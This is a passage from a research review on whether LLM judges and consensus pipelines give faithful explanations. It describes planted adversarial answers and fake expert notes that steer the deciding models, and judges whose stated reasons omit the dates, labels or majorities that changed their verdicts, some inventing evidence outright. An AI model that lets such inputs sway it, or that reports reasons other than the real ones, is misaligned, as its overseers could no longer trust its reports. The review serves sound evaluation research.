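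Asking a model what would have happened without a given candidate would take much less computation. Lu and colleagues tested this kind of prediction with whole agents, asking a model how a team would do without one of them. On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. More capable models were not consistently better at these predictions.

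### What a faithful explanation should say

For Majority, a faithful explanation would be, "All three candidates answered X. Any two would have been enough, so no single one decided it." For Solver, it would be, "The task itself led to X, and the candidates would not have changed that." In the psychiatric case, the symptoms and the majority may each have been sufficient, so a faithful explanation would have to name both. Each of these explanations predicts particular rows of the table, so a tester can check whether it is false.

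"Each model contributed a third" would be a poor description of Majority's Shapley values. A system that answers X only if all three candidates do, and one that answers X if any of them does, also give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes a related point about two identical models, either of which could do the whole job. Both receive positive Shapley values, so the values don't show that one of them is superfluous. With three members, publishing all eight outcomes is better than summarising them. Ten members would need 1,024 combinations, so a tester would have to test only a sample.

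Even the full table may not show the cause, because two deciding models can give the same answers for different reasons. One could adopt the candidates' answer when all three agree and solve the task itself when they are split. Another could always solve the task first and give way only if all three candidates contradict it. If the task points to X, both models answer Y in the bottom row, where all three candidates say Y, and X in the other seven. But when all three candidates say X, the first model gets its answer from them and the second gets it from the task.

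Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it otherwise. A causal model that records only who threw treats the two throws the same way, so Chockler and Halpern add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. The equivalent here is evidence about the steps between the deciding model's input and its answer.

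### When software counts the votes

A developer can make the majority account true by replacing the deciding model with a fixed rule that counts the members' answers and returns the most common one. The task then affects the decision only through those answers, and their order and labels matter only if the rule uses them to break ties. "Two of the three models advised refusal, so the system refused" is then an exact explanation, and anyone with the preserved record can recompute the result.

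This works only for answers that software can count. Two podcast scripts are never the same, and even short labels can be ambiguous. In the radio example, the result would depend on whether the rule counts "SSVT unknow" as a vote for SSVT, a vote for "unknown" or a separate class. Someone has to choose in advance, and a complete explanation would include that choice.

The explanation also leaves out why each member voted as it did, because a fixed rule makes only one step of the pipeline transparent. Suppose two members advised refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode. The vote count would be accurate, but the applicant would learn nothing about the postcode. The EU's highest court requires companies to explain which of a customer's data they used and how, and a vote count doesn't include that information. To explain the votes, someone would have to run the same kind of test on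 each member, changing the postcode and seeing whether its advice changes.

### The objection that edited inputs are unnatural

All of these tests depend on inputs that never occurred. A deciding model that receives three confident wrong answers to an easy question may behave oddly because the input is odd, and its behaviour may then reveal little about ordinary cases. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) recounts that earlier work found a similar problem in tests that delete part of an input, whose results mixed the importance of the deleted part with the strangeness of what remained. One remedy was to retrain the model on the altered inputs, which someone who rents a deciding model from another company can rarely do.

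The results of Abbas and colleagues justify the worry. One model gave the date from its memory instead of the edited one in 4.6% of cases when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of its records, their largest model reported the false value but added the true one and a warning that the source looked wrong.

A tester can reduce the problem by using realistic replacements. Cheah and colleagues generate several possible insertions and keep the one that reads most naturally. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares each case with similar real cases from the same dataset instead of inventing edits. Consensus pipelines are well suited to this because their members actually disagree. If a member sometimes answers Y when rerun, or if another model answers Y, the tester can use that answer word for word. Chockler and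 Halpern mention a version of their theory that similarly counts only "allowable" circumstances, so that nobody can establish a cause by imagining an unreasonable situation.

The replacement should also be complete. Abbas and colleagues first edited the text of the passages but not the titles, where models could still read the original value. When they edited the titles too, the measured rate of answers from memory fell by roughly half. A tester would make the same mistake by changing a candidate's final label to Y but leaving three paragraphs of argument for X.

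On some easy tasks no competent model ever answers Y, so the case in the bottom row of the table never occurs naturally. The tester can still run it, but the result shows how the deciding model handles an unusual failure of all its members. If the deciding model rejects their answers and explains what is wrong with them, that is good evidence that it can check answers against the task, but weaker evidence that it did so in the original case, where there was nothing to reject.

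## Experiments that change the candidate answers and watch the final decision

Several research groups have inserted wrong candidate answers, removed agents or changed what a deciding model could read. Most were studying accuracy and recorded only the final decision. Their results are still relevant to explanations, because a faithful explanation has to mention whatever changed the decision.

### Planting wrong answers

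Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a consensus pipeline in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. Five member models separately answered a question, each with a short reason. The deciding model then read the question and all five answers, in random order, and gave its own. Ko and colleagues secretly instructed some of the members to argue for the same wrong option. They varied the number of these adversaries, the model used for them, and the length and style of their arguments.

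The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on questions about race and ethnicity. The passage contains enough information to answer the "settled" questions but not the "open" ones, for which the correct answer is "unknown". GPT-4o and o4-mini are OpenAI models, and o4-mini reasons at length before it answers.

| Adversaries among the five | GPT-4o, open | GPT-4o, settled | o4-mini, open | o4-mini, settled |
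|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 98.7 | 97.5 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 66.8 | 88.4 |
| 4 | 47.4 | 59.7 | 54.7 | 82.6 |
| 5 | 23.7 | 51.6 | 27.8 | 71.7 |

Neither model simply counted votes or ignored the candidates. Counting votes would have produced scores close to 100 in the first three rows and zero in the last three, while ignoring the candidates would have produced about the same score in every row. With three wrong candidates out of five, GPT-4o still answered 88% of the open questions correctly, so it usually sided with the minority. It also answered 98% of them correctly with no candidates. If it had answered one of these questions correctly with three correct candidates and written that it followed the majority, the majority would usually have made no difference to its answer.

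The same model can also behave differently on another task. When Qwen2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, faced three adversaries, it still answered 94% of the open race questions correctly. But on yes-or-no questions about whether a request required an outside tool, its accuracy fell from 56% when it worked alone to 9%, and it followed the wrong majority almost every time. A stock explanation that the model followed the majority would therefore be accurate for the tool questions but false for most of the race questions.

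The deciding model's accuracy also depended on which model wrote the wrong answers. With three adversaries, a 7B Qwen deciding model scored 46% on the tool questions when the adversaries were copies of itself and 28% when they were the 14B version. Ko and colleagues call this "perceived expertise", but the prompt labelled the candidates only by number, so any sign of expertise had to come from the text. More capable adversaries weren't always more effective. When the 14B model was deciding, GPT-4o adversaries lowered its score on the stereotype questions slightly less than copies of the 14B model did. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments are more persuasive between models from the same family.

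The length of the adversary's argument had a large effect on some tasks and hardly any on others. A single adversary lowered the 14B model's accuracy on settled gender questions to 81% with a one-sentence argument and to 72% with three paragraphs. On science exam questions, the same change in length lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Ko and colleagues conclude that "verbosity alone" can override the evidence, but a three-paragraph argument has room for more reasons than a one-sentence one. To isolate length, they would have had to pad the short argument without adding to its content.

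The style of argument had no consistent effect on the 7B model. Appeals to authority, logic or emotion lowered the 14B model's score by up to 7 points on open questions but did not lower it on settled ones.

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to a working pipeline. The deciding models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at resisting misleading answers. The member models in a real pipeline are not instructed to mislead, although they can still agree on a wrong answer.

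### The explanations from that experiment

In the main runs, Ko and colleagues instructed the deciding model not to explain itself. For a small case study, they replaced that instruction with a request for its reasoning, and they printed four of the resulting explanations. Each of the four cases was meant to illustrate one of the influences they had studied, and the deciding model was wrong in all of them.

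Only one explanation mentions the influence it was chosen to illustrate. In that case, the model faced three adversaries and wrote that "the majority of the responses" pointed to the wrong option. It also gave its own reason, that the passage relied on a single witness.

The case about expertise had four correct candidates from the 7B model and a wrong one from the 14B model. In its explanation, the deciding model discussed the passage and mentioned no other agent, yet Ko and colleagues write that its reasoning gave disproportionate weight to the stronger model's argument. In the case about length, the deciding model acknowledged that several agents favored the correct answer, then rejected it, saying the passage was not explicit enough. It didn't mention the long argument on the other side. In the case about emotional language, it named the two agents it had followed and called their view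 "more nuanced", but didn't mention their tone.

Four cases can't establish that these models' explanations concealed what influenced their answers. On settled gender questions, the 7B model was wrong about 18% of the time with no adversaries and about 25% of the time with one from the 14B model, so the mistake in the expertise case could easily have happened without the adversary. To test whether the adversary changed the answers, Ko and colleagues would have had to rerun each of the four questions with the adversary replaced, and they report no such reruns. They also treat the explanations as evidence of what influenced the model, which assumes that the explanations are faithful.

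### Removing an agent and running the system again

Li and colleagues blocked one message channel at a time, as the previous section described, and also removed whole agents. In their teams, unlike in a consensus pipeline, some agents read others' answers before giving their own. A final agent then reads all the answers and decides. The researchers published four detailed cases, summarizing what each agent received and produced.

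In one case, the question was which worker uses a "paddy wagon", and the correct answer was B, a police officer. In the original run, an expert agent supplied search terms that linked the phrase to the police, and the team answered B. Li and colleagues then removed the expert. The agent playing a mathematician now took the phrase literally, as a wagon for unmilled rice, and chose C, a rice farmer. A historian who read the mathematician's answer also chose C. A critic and a psychologist, who had read nobody else's answer, both chose B, but the final agent chose C.

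The vote was two against two, so the final agent can't have been following a majority. If it had given more weight to independent votes, it would have favored B, because one of the two agents that voted for C had just read the other's vote. The published trace doesn't show why the agent chose C. It may have found the case for C more persuasive, or the order of the answers may have affected it.

Li and colleagues warn that the two runs were independent, with some randomness in the wording, so the case doesn't prove that removing the expert caused the error. Another case shows why this matters. A word problem gives the numbers of files and apps on a phone and asks how many apps the owner deleted. In the original run, an analyst confused files with apps and answered 47. Two agents who read the analyst's work repeated the mistake, and the final agent chose 47 over the one correct answer, 3. After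 Li and colleagues removed one of those two agents, a programmer, the whole team answered 3.

At least part of the improvement was luck, although the accompanying figure attributes it to removing a "misleading node". The analyst read only the question in both runs and got it right the second time. Removing the programmer can't have caused that, because the programmer's answer never reached the analyst. Testing a pipeline by removing a member requires repeating both versions several times, as Li and colleagues did when they scored individual channels, with five runs of each.

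### When a deciding model rescues a minority answer

When the deciding model overrules a wrong majority, that looks like good evidence that it weighed the candidates' reasons. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, measured how often this happens. In one set of experiments, five copies of a model answered medical questions. Software pooled the evidence from their answers and removed the vote counts, the agents' names and any explicit link between a piece of evidence and an answer. A judge model then read the pool and decided.

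Even so, when the most common answer was wrong and a less common one was right, the system chose the most common answer in 60% of cases. It did so in 73% of cases in a version where each agent read the others' answers and revised its own, and the judge saw the answers from both rounds. Hiding the votes evidently doesn't remove the majority's influence. One likely reason is that a popular answer comes with more evidence. A judge could then report that it followed the evidence without mentioning that popularity had determined how much evidence each answer had.

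Ji and colleagues got better results from a judge that ranked the candidates. They had a model answer each question many times and drew pools of eight from these answers. The judge saw the question, the options and the eight written reasons in shuffled order, without their answers. Across 81,390 pools, a majority vote was right 63.8% of the time and the judge's first choice was right 69.0% of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy to about 70.9%.

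The combination is simple arithmetic. In a pool of eight, a candidate in place i, counting from 0, receives the weight

w = (8 − i)ᵗ

and the answer with the largest total wins. If t is 0, every candidate counts equally and the rule is a majority vote. If t is 5, the first candidate outweighs the other seven together, so the judge alone decides. If t is 2, the weights run 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. An answer that holds the first two places then has 113 points and beats any answer supported by the other six, which have 91. Software applies this rule, so a system could report exactly how much the votes and the ranking each contributed. The ranking itself would still need an explanation, and the judge returned none.

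The judge's first choice beat the majority vote by 6 to 8 points on questions where the correct answer was rare or moderately common among the generated answers. When more than 62.5% of the answers were correct, the judge did 3 points worse than the vote because it sometimes overruled a correct majority. On questions that the model almost never answered correctly, the judge was more likely to rank a wrong reason above a correct one than the reverse, so a decision to overrule the majority does not necessarily reflect careful judgment.

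A successful rescue also does not show how the judge did it. The judge might have checked the eight reasons for errors, or it might have solved the question itself and ranked the candidates that agreed with its solution highest. The second possibility is hard to dismiss in one comparison, where a model called Mimo wrote 16 candidates per question with its reasoning mode off and DeepSeek ranked them with reasoning on. Majority voting got 20% of the questions right, and DeepSeek's first choice got 58%. A judge that relied mostly on its own solution could produce a gap like that. An explanation that praised the winning candidate's reasoning would then describe something that had little to do with the choice.

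Ji and colleagues tested what the judge relied on by moving the written reasons from one candidate to another, using 713 pools in which correct answers were outnumbered. The judge ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one 65.5% of the time when the reasons were in place and 48.2% of the time, about the same as guessing, when they were moved. They conclude that the judge depends on the match between a reason and its conclusion. But the 65.5% was measured when the judge saw only the reasons. If the answers were also hidden in the moved version, any judge that ranked reasons by their content would have dropped to about chance, because the good reasons were now attached to different candidates. The result would then show that the judge read the reasons, but not that it checked whether they supported the answers.

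Developers can also train a deciding model to recognize correct answers that only a minority of the candidates give. In *The Majority is not always right* (2025), Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a model called AggLM to read several solutions and write a final one. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and mixed problems where most of the solutions were right with problems where most were wrong. AggLM outperformed majority voting. This training teaches the model to use the candidates well, but rewarding correct answers does nothing to make the model explain that use accurately.

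### What agreement is worth as a reason

If a deciding model follows the majority and reports this accurately, its explanation is faithful, but the majority's agreement may still be a poor reason to believe the answer.

"All three models agree" is an accurate report whenever the models give the same answer, but how likely that answer is to be correct depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three models each answer a two-option question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and all three are wrong in 0.8% (0.2³), so a unanimous answer is correct 98.5% of the time. If the models always give the same answer, a unanimous answer is correct only 80% of the time, no better than one model alone. If they always give the same answer in half of the cases and answer independently in the rest, a unanimous answer is correct 86%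 of the time.

Real models share many of their mistakes. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five open models from three families. On mathematics problems that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Coincidence can't explain much of this agreement, since a mathematics problem has so many possible wrong answers.

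The researchers also gave the models strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Their agreement reached 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, which accounts for how often each model picks each letter and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Some models must therefore have responded to the strings in similar ways, so shared facts from training can't be the only source of agreement between models.

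Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 125 votes per question, 25 from each of five models, on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. No method of combining the votes was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The study could have missed modest gains because three of its question sets had only 100 questions each and the fourth had 35.

Weighting votes by the models' stated confidence didn't help either, because their confidence was almost as closely correlated with the number of other models that agreed as with correctness. So when a deciding model writes that it preferred the more confident candidate, it may in effect be citing how many models agreed with that candidate.

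*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, reports the same problem in a much larger panel. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though some of that agreement would happen by chance because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the correct answer was nearly always available to a deciding model that could recognize it.

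However, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement among independently trained models can select correct answers better than process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Its analysis predicts that this advantage depends mainly on how uncorrelated the models' errors are. That fits the arithmetic above, and it means the value of agreement has to be measured for each set of models and each kind of task.

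A deciding model can't measure how often the members are wrong together from only a few candidate answers. The developer can, by running the members on past cases with known answers. An explanation could then state that two of three members agreed and that such agreement had been right 86% of the time on similar cases. This figure would be particularly useful for the psychiatric system of Bandara and colleagues, whose members were fine-tuned on the same set of conversations.

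## Experiments that plant an irrelevant cue and look for it in the stated reasons

In some experiments, researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as a date or an author label, that has no bearing on which answer is better. They then check whether the cue changes the decision. If it does, a faithful explanation would have to mention the cue, so they also check whether the explanation mentions it.

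### From exam questions to judges

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as an expert's suggested answer, and found that the models' answers moved towards the suggestion while their written reasoning didn't mention it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

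In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. In one hint, a Stanford professor supposedly favoured a particular wrong answer. In another, the model itself had supposedly chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Young counted only cases where the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it, which left 10,276. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

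These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. The 69.7% came from a classifier model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which first searched for key phrases and counted any match as acknowledgment, gave 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. The gap probably arises because a model can mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as its reason. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double what Chen and colleagues had measured. Young suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain part of the difference.

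### Two answers with swapped dates

The experiments that come closest to testing comparison explanations use a judge, a model that reads two answers, picks the better one and gives a reason, without writing an answer of its own.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. Each model judged each pair twice. The first time, the prompt stated that Response 1 dated from 2025 and Response 2 from 1950. The second time, the dates were swapped and everything else stayed the same. The researchers ran the same test with labels that attributed the responses to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source.

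They report two measures. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label as a reason for the verdict. They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels change places, but they calculate it as a difference between two selection rates:

shift = P(picks Response 1 | 1 is new, 2 is old) − P(picks Response 1 | 1 is old, 2 is new)

On the factual questions, GPT-4o picked Response 1 in 72% of pairs when that response was labeled with the recent date and in 42% when it was labeled with the old one. Neither judge mentioned any of the labels in its explanations. Instead, they praised qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

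### What the two measures count

Because the shift is a net difference, flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose GPT-4o picked the response with the recent date both times in *a* pairs, the response with the old date both times in *b* pairs, and the same response regardless of the dates in the rest. The calculation then gives *a* − *b* = 30. Response 2 won only 28 pairs when it had the old date, so *b* is at most 28 and *a* is at most 58. GPT-4o therefore changed its verdict on between 30 and 86 of the 100 pairs.

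One advantage of the cancelling is that it removes most chance changes from the net figure, since they are about as likely to go in one direction as in the other. Even if 86 verdicts had flipped at random, a net difference of 30 would be more than three standard deviations from zero, so the date almost certainly had an effect. Some of the smaller results are much less certain. On the factual questions, GPT-4o's preference for answers by a language model over answers from an unknown source is based on selection rates of 43% and 39%, a difference of four pairs.

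The acknowledgment rate covers every explanation, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. If the rate is zero, none of the explanations for flipped verdicts mentioned the label. With a higher rate, we may not be able to tell how many of them did. For example, if half of all explanations mention the label and a third of the verdicts flip, the label could be mentioned in the explanations for all of the flipped verdicts or for none of them.

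Marioriyad and colleagues also write that a faithful judge should have a low shift rate and a high acknowledgment rate. But a judge that ignores the date has no reason to mention it, and its explanation would be false if it cited the date. A judge that always picked the newer answer and said so would be faithful, even if it judged badly. Its preference might also be reasonable, since a factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date.

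### Verdict first, reason second

In *The Silent Judge*, the model must give the number of the better response first and then a reason. Language models write their output in order, so the reason cannot have shaped the verdict, and every explanation in the experiment is post-hoc.

A post-hoc explanation can still be accurate, so GPT-4o's omission of the date is still a failure. But the result is weaker evidence about a pipeline whose deciding model compares the candidates before deciding, as in the psychiatric workflow of Bandara and colleagues, because there the comparison could influence the decision. Swapping the two fields in the prompt and repeating the test would show how much the order matters.

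The prompt's wording may also explain some of the failures to mention the date. It describes the reason as "a brief explanation of why this response is better", which is about the response rather than the judge. "Because it was written in 2025" would be a strange answer to that, even from a judge that had relied on the date. A fairer test would have the judge explain what led to its choice, including anything in the prompt that affected it.

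### Judges that mention the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The prompt again put the verdict before the reason. Most judges still rarely mentioned the labels, even when the labels had a very large effect. With the short stories, Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points towards the recent date and never mentioned the date.

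Two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, were exceptions on the factual questions. The table compares them with GPT-4o. A positive shift for ethnicity means the judge favoured the answer attributed to a Black author.

| Judge | Date: shift (points) | Date: explanations that mention it | Ethnicity: shift (points) | Ethnicity: explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | −1 | 0% |
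| Gemma 3 | 37 | 46% | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 57% | −3 | 46% |

Gemma and Qwen3 mentioned the date in about half of their explanations, and the date affected their verdicts as much as it affected GPT-4o's. The published rates don't show whether the mentions came in explanations of the verdicts that flipped. If they did, these two judges' explanations reflected the date's influence fairly well.

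The ethnicity results show the opposite mismatch. Qwen3 mentioned the label in almost half of its explanations, although swapping it made almost no net difference to the verdicts. Perhaps Qwen3 cited ethnicity as a reason when it had no effect, which would make those explanations false. It might also have mentioned the label only to dismiss it, or the label might have moved verdicts in both directions. Telling these apart would require the verdicts for each pair and a clear rule for what counts as a mention. Neither paper describes how the researchers classified the explanations, and Young's results suggest that the choice of method could change the rates a great deal.

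A judge's acknowledgment rate on one task also doesn't carry over to another. With the short stories, Gemma's date shift was still 31 points, but its acknowledgment rate fell from 46% to zero. A developer who checked the explanations on factual questions would greatly overestimate how faithfully the same model explains its choices between podcast scripts.

### Labels or position?

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether explanations change along with the labels. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was clearly better.

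In the first of five conditions, the judge saw no labels. In the second, labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older extractive software, which picks out sentences from the document. Tapwal and colleagues call these the true labels, although the second is false for paraphrased pairs. The third condition reversed the labels, and the fourth replaced them with an impressive but meaningless badge. In the fifth, the judge gave a verdict with the reversed labels, then saw the true ones and could revise the verdict.

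Under the simplest prompt, which asks for a verdict and a short explanation, the judges chose summary 1 this many times out of 1,000:

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Meaningless badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

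The judges kept choosing summary 1 when the labels were reversed. They should have switched to summary 2 if the jump from the first column to the second came mainly from a preference for the summary with the language-model label, which is how Tapwal and colleagues interpret it. Applying the calculation from *The Silent Judge* to these counts gives a shift of 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the other three.

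If the models favoured the first-listed summary only when the prompt contained labels, that would explain most of the table. Qwen's response to the badge is the clear exception. This explanation can't be confirmed or ruled out from the paper because its descriptions of the order conflict. According to the methods section, the order was randomised for every trial, but the appendix describes the candidates as fixed. The appendix also describes the labels as fixed in the reversed condition, so they may have been applied incorrectly. Showing every pair in both orders under both sets of labels would separate the effect of position from the effect of the label.

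The evidence about explanations is weaker still. Tapwal and colleagues selected the cases where the verdict was the same with and without labels, and measured how far the explanation had moved:

distance = (1 − cos) / 2

Here cos is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. It is 1 for identical texts and usually around 0 for unrelated ones, so unrelated texts have a distance of about 0.5. The reported average distances are 0.75 to 0.81, but two comments on the same pair of summaries can hardly be further apart than unrelated texts, so these figures probably come from some other calculation. In separate tests, where the researchers padded one summary or gave it a more confident tone, the same measure was between 0.08 and 0.28, which is much more believable.

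A second measure records whether each explanation's wording is closer to a description of the label the condition favours or to one of the other label. Mistral scored about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three at most about 0.10. The paper treats higher scores as a sign that the explanation follows the label. But any average below 0.5 means the explanations more often resembled the other label's description, so interpreting the scores would require a comparison with unlabelled explanations. These scores don't establish that the judges reworded their explanations to suit the labels, though they may well have done so.

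### Locking the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, backing every note with a quotation and giving no verdict. The notes are then final, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The total scores determine the verdict, and the explanation may refer only to the notes.

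When the true labels replaced the reversed ones, judges with the simple prompt revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts, while judges with locked evidence revised 5% to 22%.

Mistral revised 76% of its verdicts when one set of labels replaced the other, but this figure is hard to attribute to the labels, because Mistral chose summary 1 in every trial with either set. The correction itself, or the chance to answer again, probably prompted many of these changes.

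Ties make the second figure harder to interpret. The simple prompt never produced a tie, but with locked evidence and no labels, the judges declared one in 82% to 94% of cases, and a judge that hasn't picked a winner has less to revise. The ties were reasonable, since two human annotators marked 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs as ties. Still, Gemma must have changed some ties into choices, because it revised 22% of its verdicts and only about 8% of them had named a winner under the reversed labels.

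A third prompt, which listed the same four criteria but had no locking step, provides better evidence for locking. Without labels, it also led to ties in 71% to 84% of cases. When the true labels appeared, ties fell to between 8% and 22%, while with locked evidence they stayed between 82% and 93%. Locking therefore seems to have stopped the labels from creating preferences where there was no real difference. However, the third prompt was a weak comparison. The paper describes it as making the judge reason through the criteria before deciding, but the printed version asks for the verdict before the explanation, like the simple prompt.

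Locking also makes the explanation part of the cause of the verdict, if the scores really depend only on the notes. A reviewer can test this by editing a note and rescoring. But the printed prompt keeps the summaries and their labels visible to the judge throughout, so only an instruction prevents the judge from using them. The two-stage council of Wu and colleagues has a stricter lock, because its writer never receives the candidates. Neither arrangement guarantees that the notes are honest. A judge that can see the labels while it takes notes may write more favorable notes about the summary it already prefers.

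Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only comparisons of two summaries, reported no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds, and didn't measure the method's cost. They also consider stability under irrelevant cues necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

### Judges of 2026

The judges in these three studies are old or small by current standards. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026 alongside GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used a sounder measure than the net shift. They took the share of verdicts that changed in any direction when they added a cue, and subtracted the share that changed when they resent the same prompt. On a set of general user questions, resending the prompt changed about 5% of GPT-4o's verdicts and between 2% and 9% of the newer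 models'.

Several cues now affect verdicts much less than they did. Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 of the 2026 models' verdicts beyond the effect of repetition, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older models. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if it clearly exceeds 5 in 100. By that standard, none of the 2026 language models had a bias towards an answer that most people supposedly preferred, or towards one that carried a famous model's name. The wrong company name in the podcast prompt might therefore do little harm if a newer model makes the decision.

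Other cues still affect verdicts. Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone changed many of them, as did adding an invented citation to the better answer. These cues are less clearly irrelevant than a date, because an emotional rewrite can make an answer harder to understand and a judge may be right to distrust a citation that looks made up. The experiment didn't include date labels, and its main results concern verdicts, not explanations, so it can't show whether newer models' explanations are more likely to mention the cues that still affect their verdicts.

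*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. The AI judges in this study assessed a single piece of work, such as a database migration by an AI agent, and had tools to check it. For each task, the researchers added a note from a supposed domain expert that contradicted the judge's usual verdict. In the worst combination of judge and task set, the note overturned about 40% of previously correct verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were as vulnerable as two open-weight models. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

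A panel of three models then compared each overturned verdict with the same judge's work on the task without the note. For the two Claude judges, the panel put 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals in one category, in which the judge investigated as usual, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then gave the verdict that the note suggested. In the migration example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but still marked the work as failed. A reviewer could catch this by reading the transcript, because the evidence and the verdict conflict.

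In another category of reversals, the judge justified its verdict by making up evidence or a requirement that the task didn't contain. The open-weight judges did this more often. These reversals are harder to catch because the explanation is consistent with the verdict, so a reviewer would have to check it against the work itself to find the fault. The categories describe how the judge went wrong but don't separate explanations that cited the expert's note from those that left it out. One of the three models on the panel, Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges being examined.

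Brown and colleagues also tried a remedy similar to locking. They told Sonnet 4.6 to derive the acceptance criteria itself and to cite a specific observation for each one before passing the work. This reduced harmful reversals only from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced them to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. The checklist result suggests that asking for evidence helps little when the judge already collects the right evidence and then overrides it. It doesn't refute *Faithful or Fabricated?*, because the checklist didn't separate the notes from the scoring.

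### What a missing cue proves

Suppose that, in one of the pairs where GPT-4o's verdict changed after the dates were swapped, it first picked Response 1 as clearer and then picked Response 2 as clearer. Neither text had changed, so clarity can't explain why the verdict did. If a rerun without the swap would have given the same verdict, both explanations omit something the choice depended on, so they are at best incomplete accounts of why GPT-4o preferred one response to the other.

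The stated reasons may still be partly true. The two responses may have been almost equally good, with clarity keeping both in contention and the date deciding between them. Lukassen and colleagues found that cues had more effect on close cases in models that return a probability for each answer instead of text. In most of their tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. If GPT-4o behaves similarly, its stated reasons could be roughly right for clear cases and misleading for close ones. Members also tend to disagree on close cases, and readers need the explanation most there.

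A model's reasoning may also include a cue that its final explanation omits. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined the working text and the visible answer separately in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the working text but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The keyword search is crude, since its list includes ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which are likely to appear in a long working text anyway. But a developer who can store the deciding model's working text should add it to the preserved record, because it may mention influences that the comparison explanation omits.

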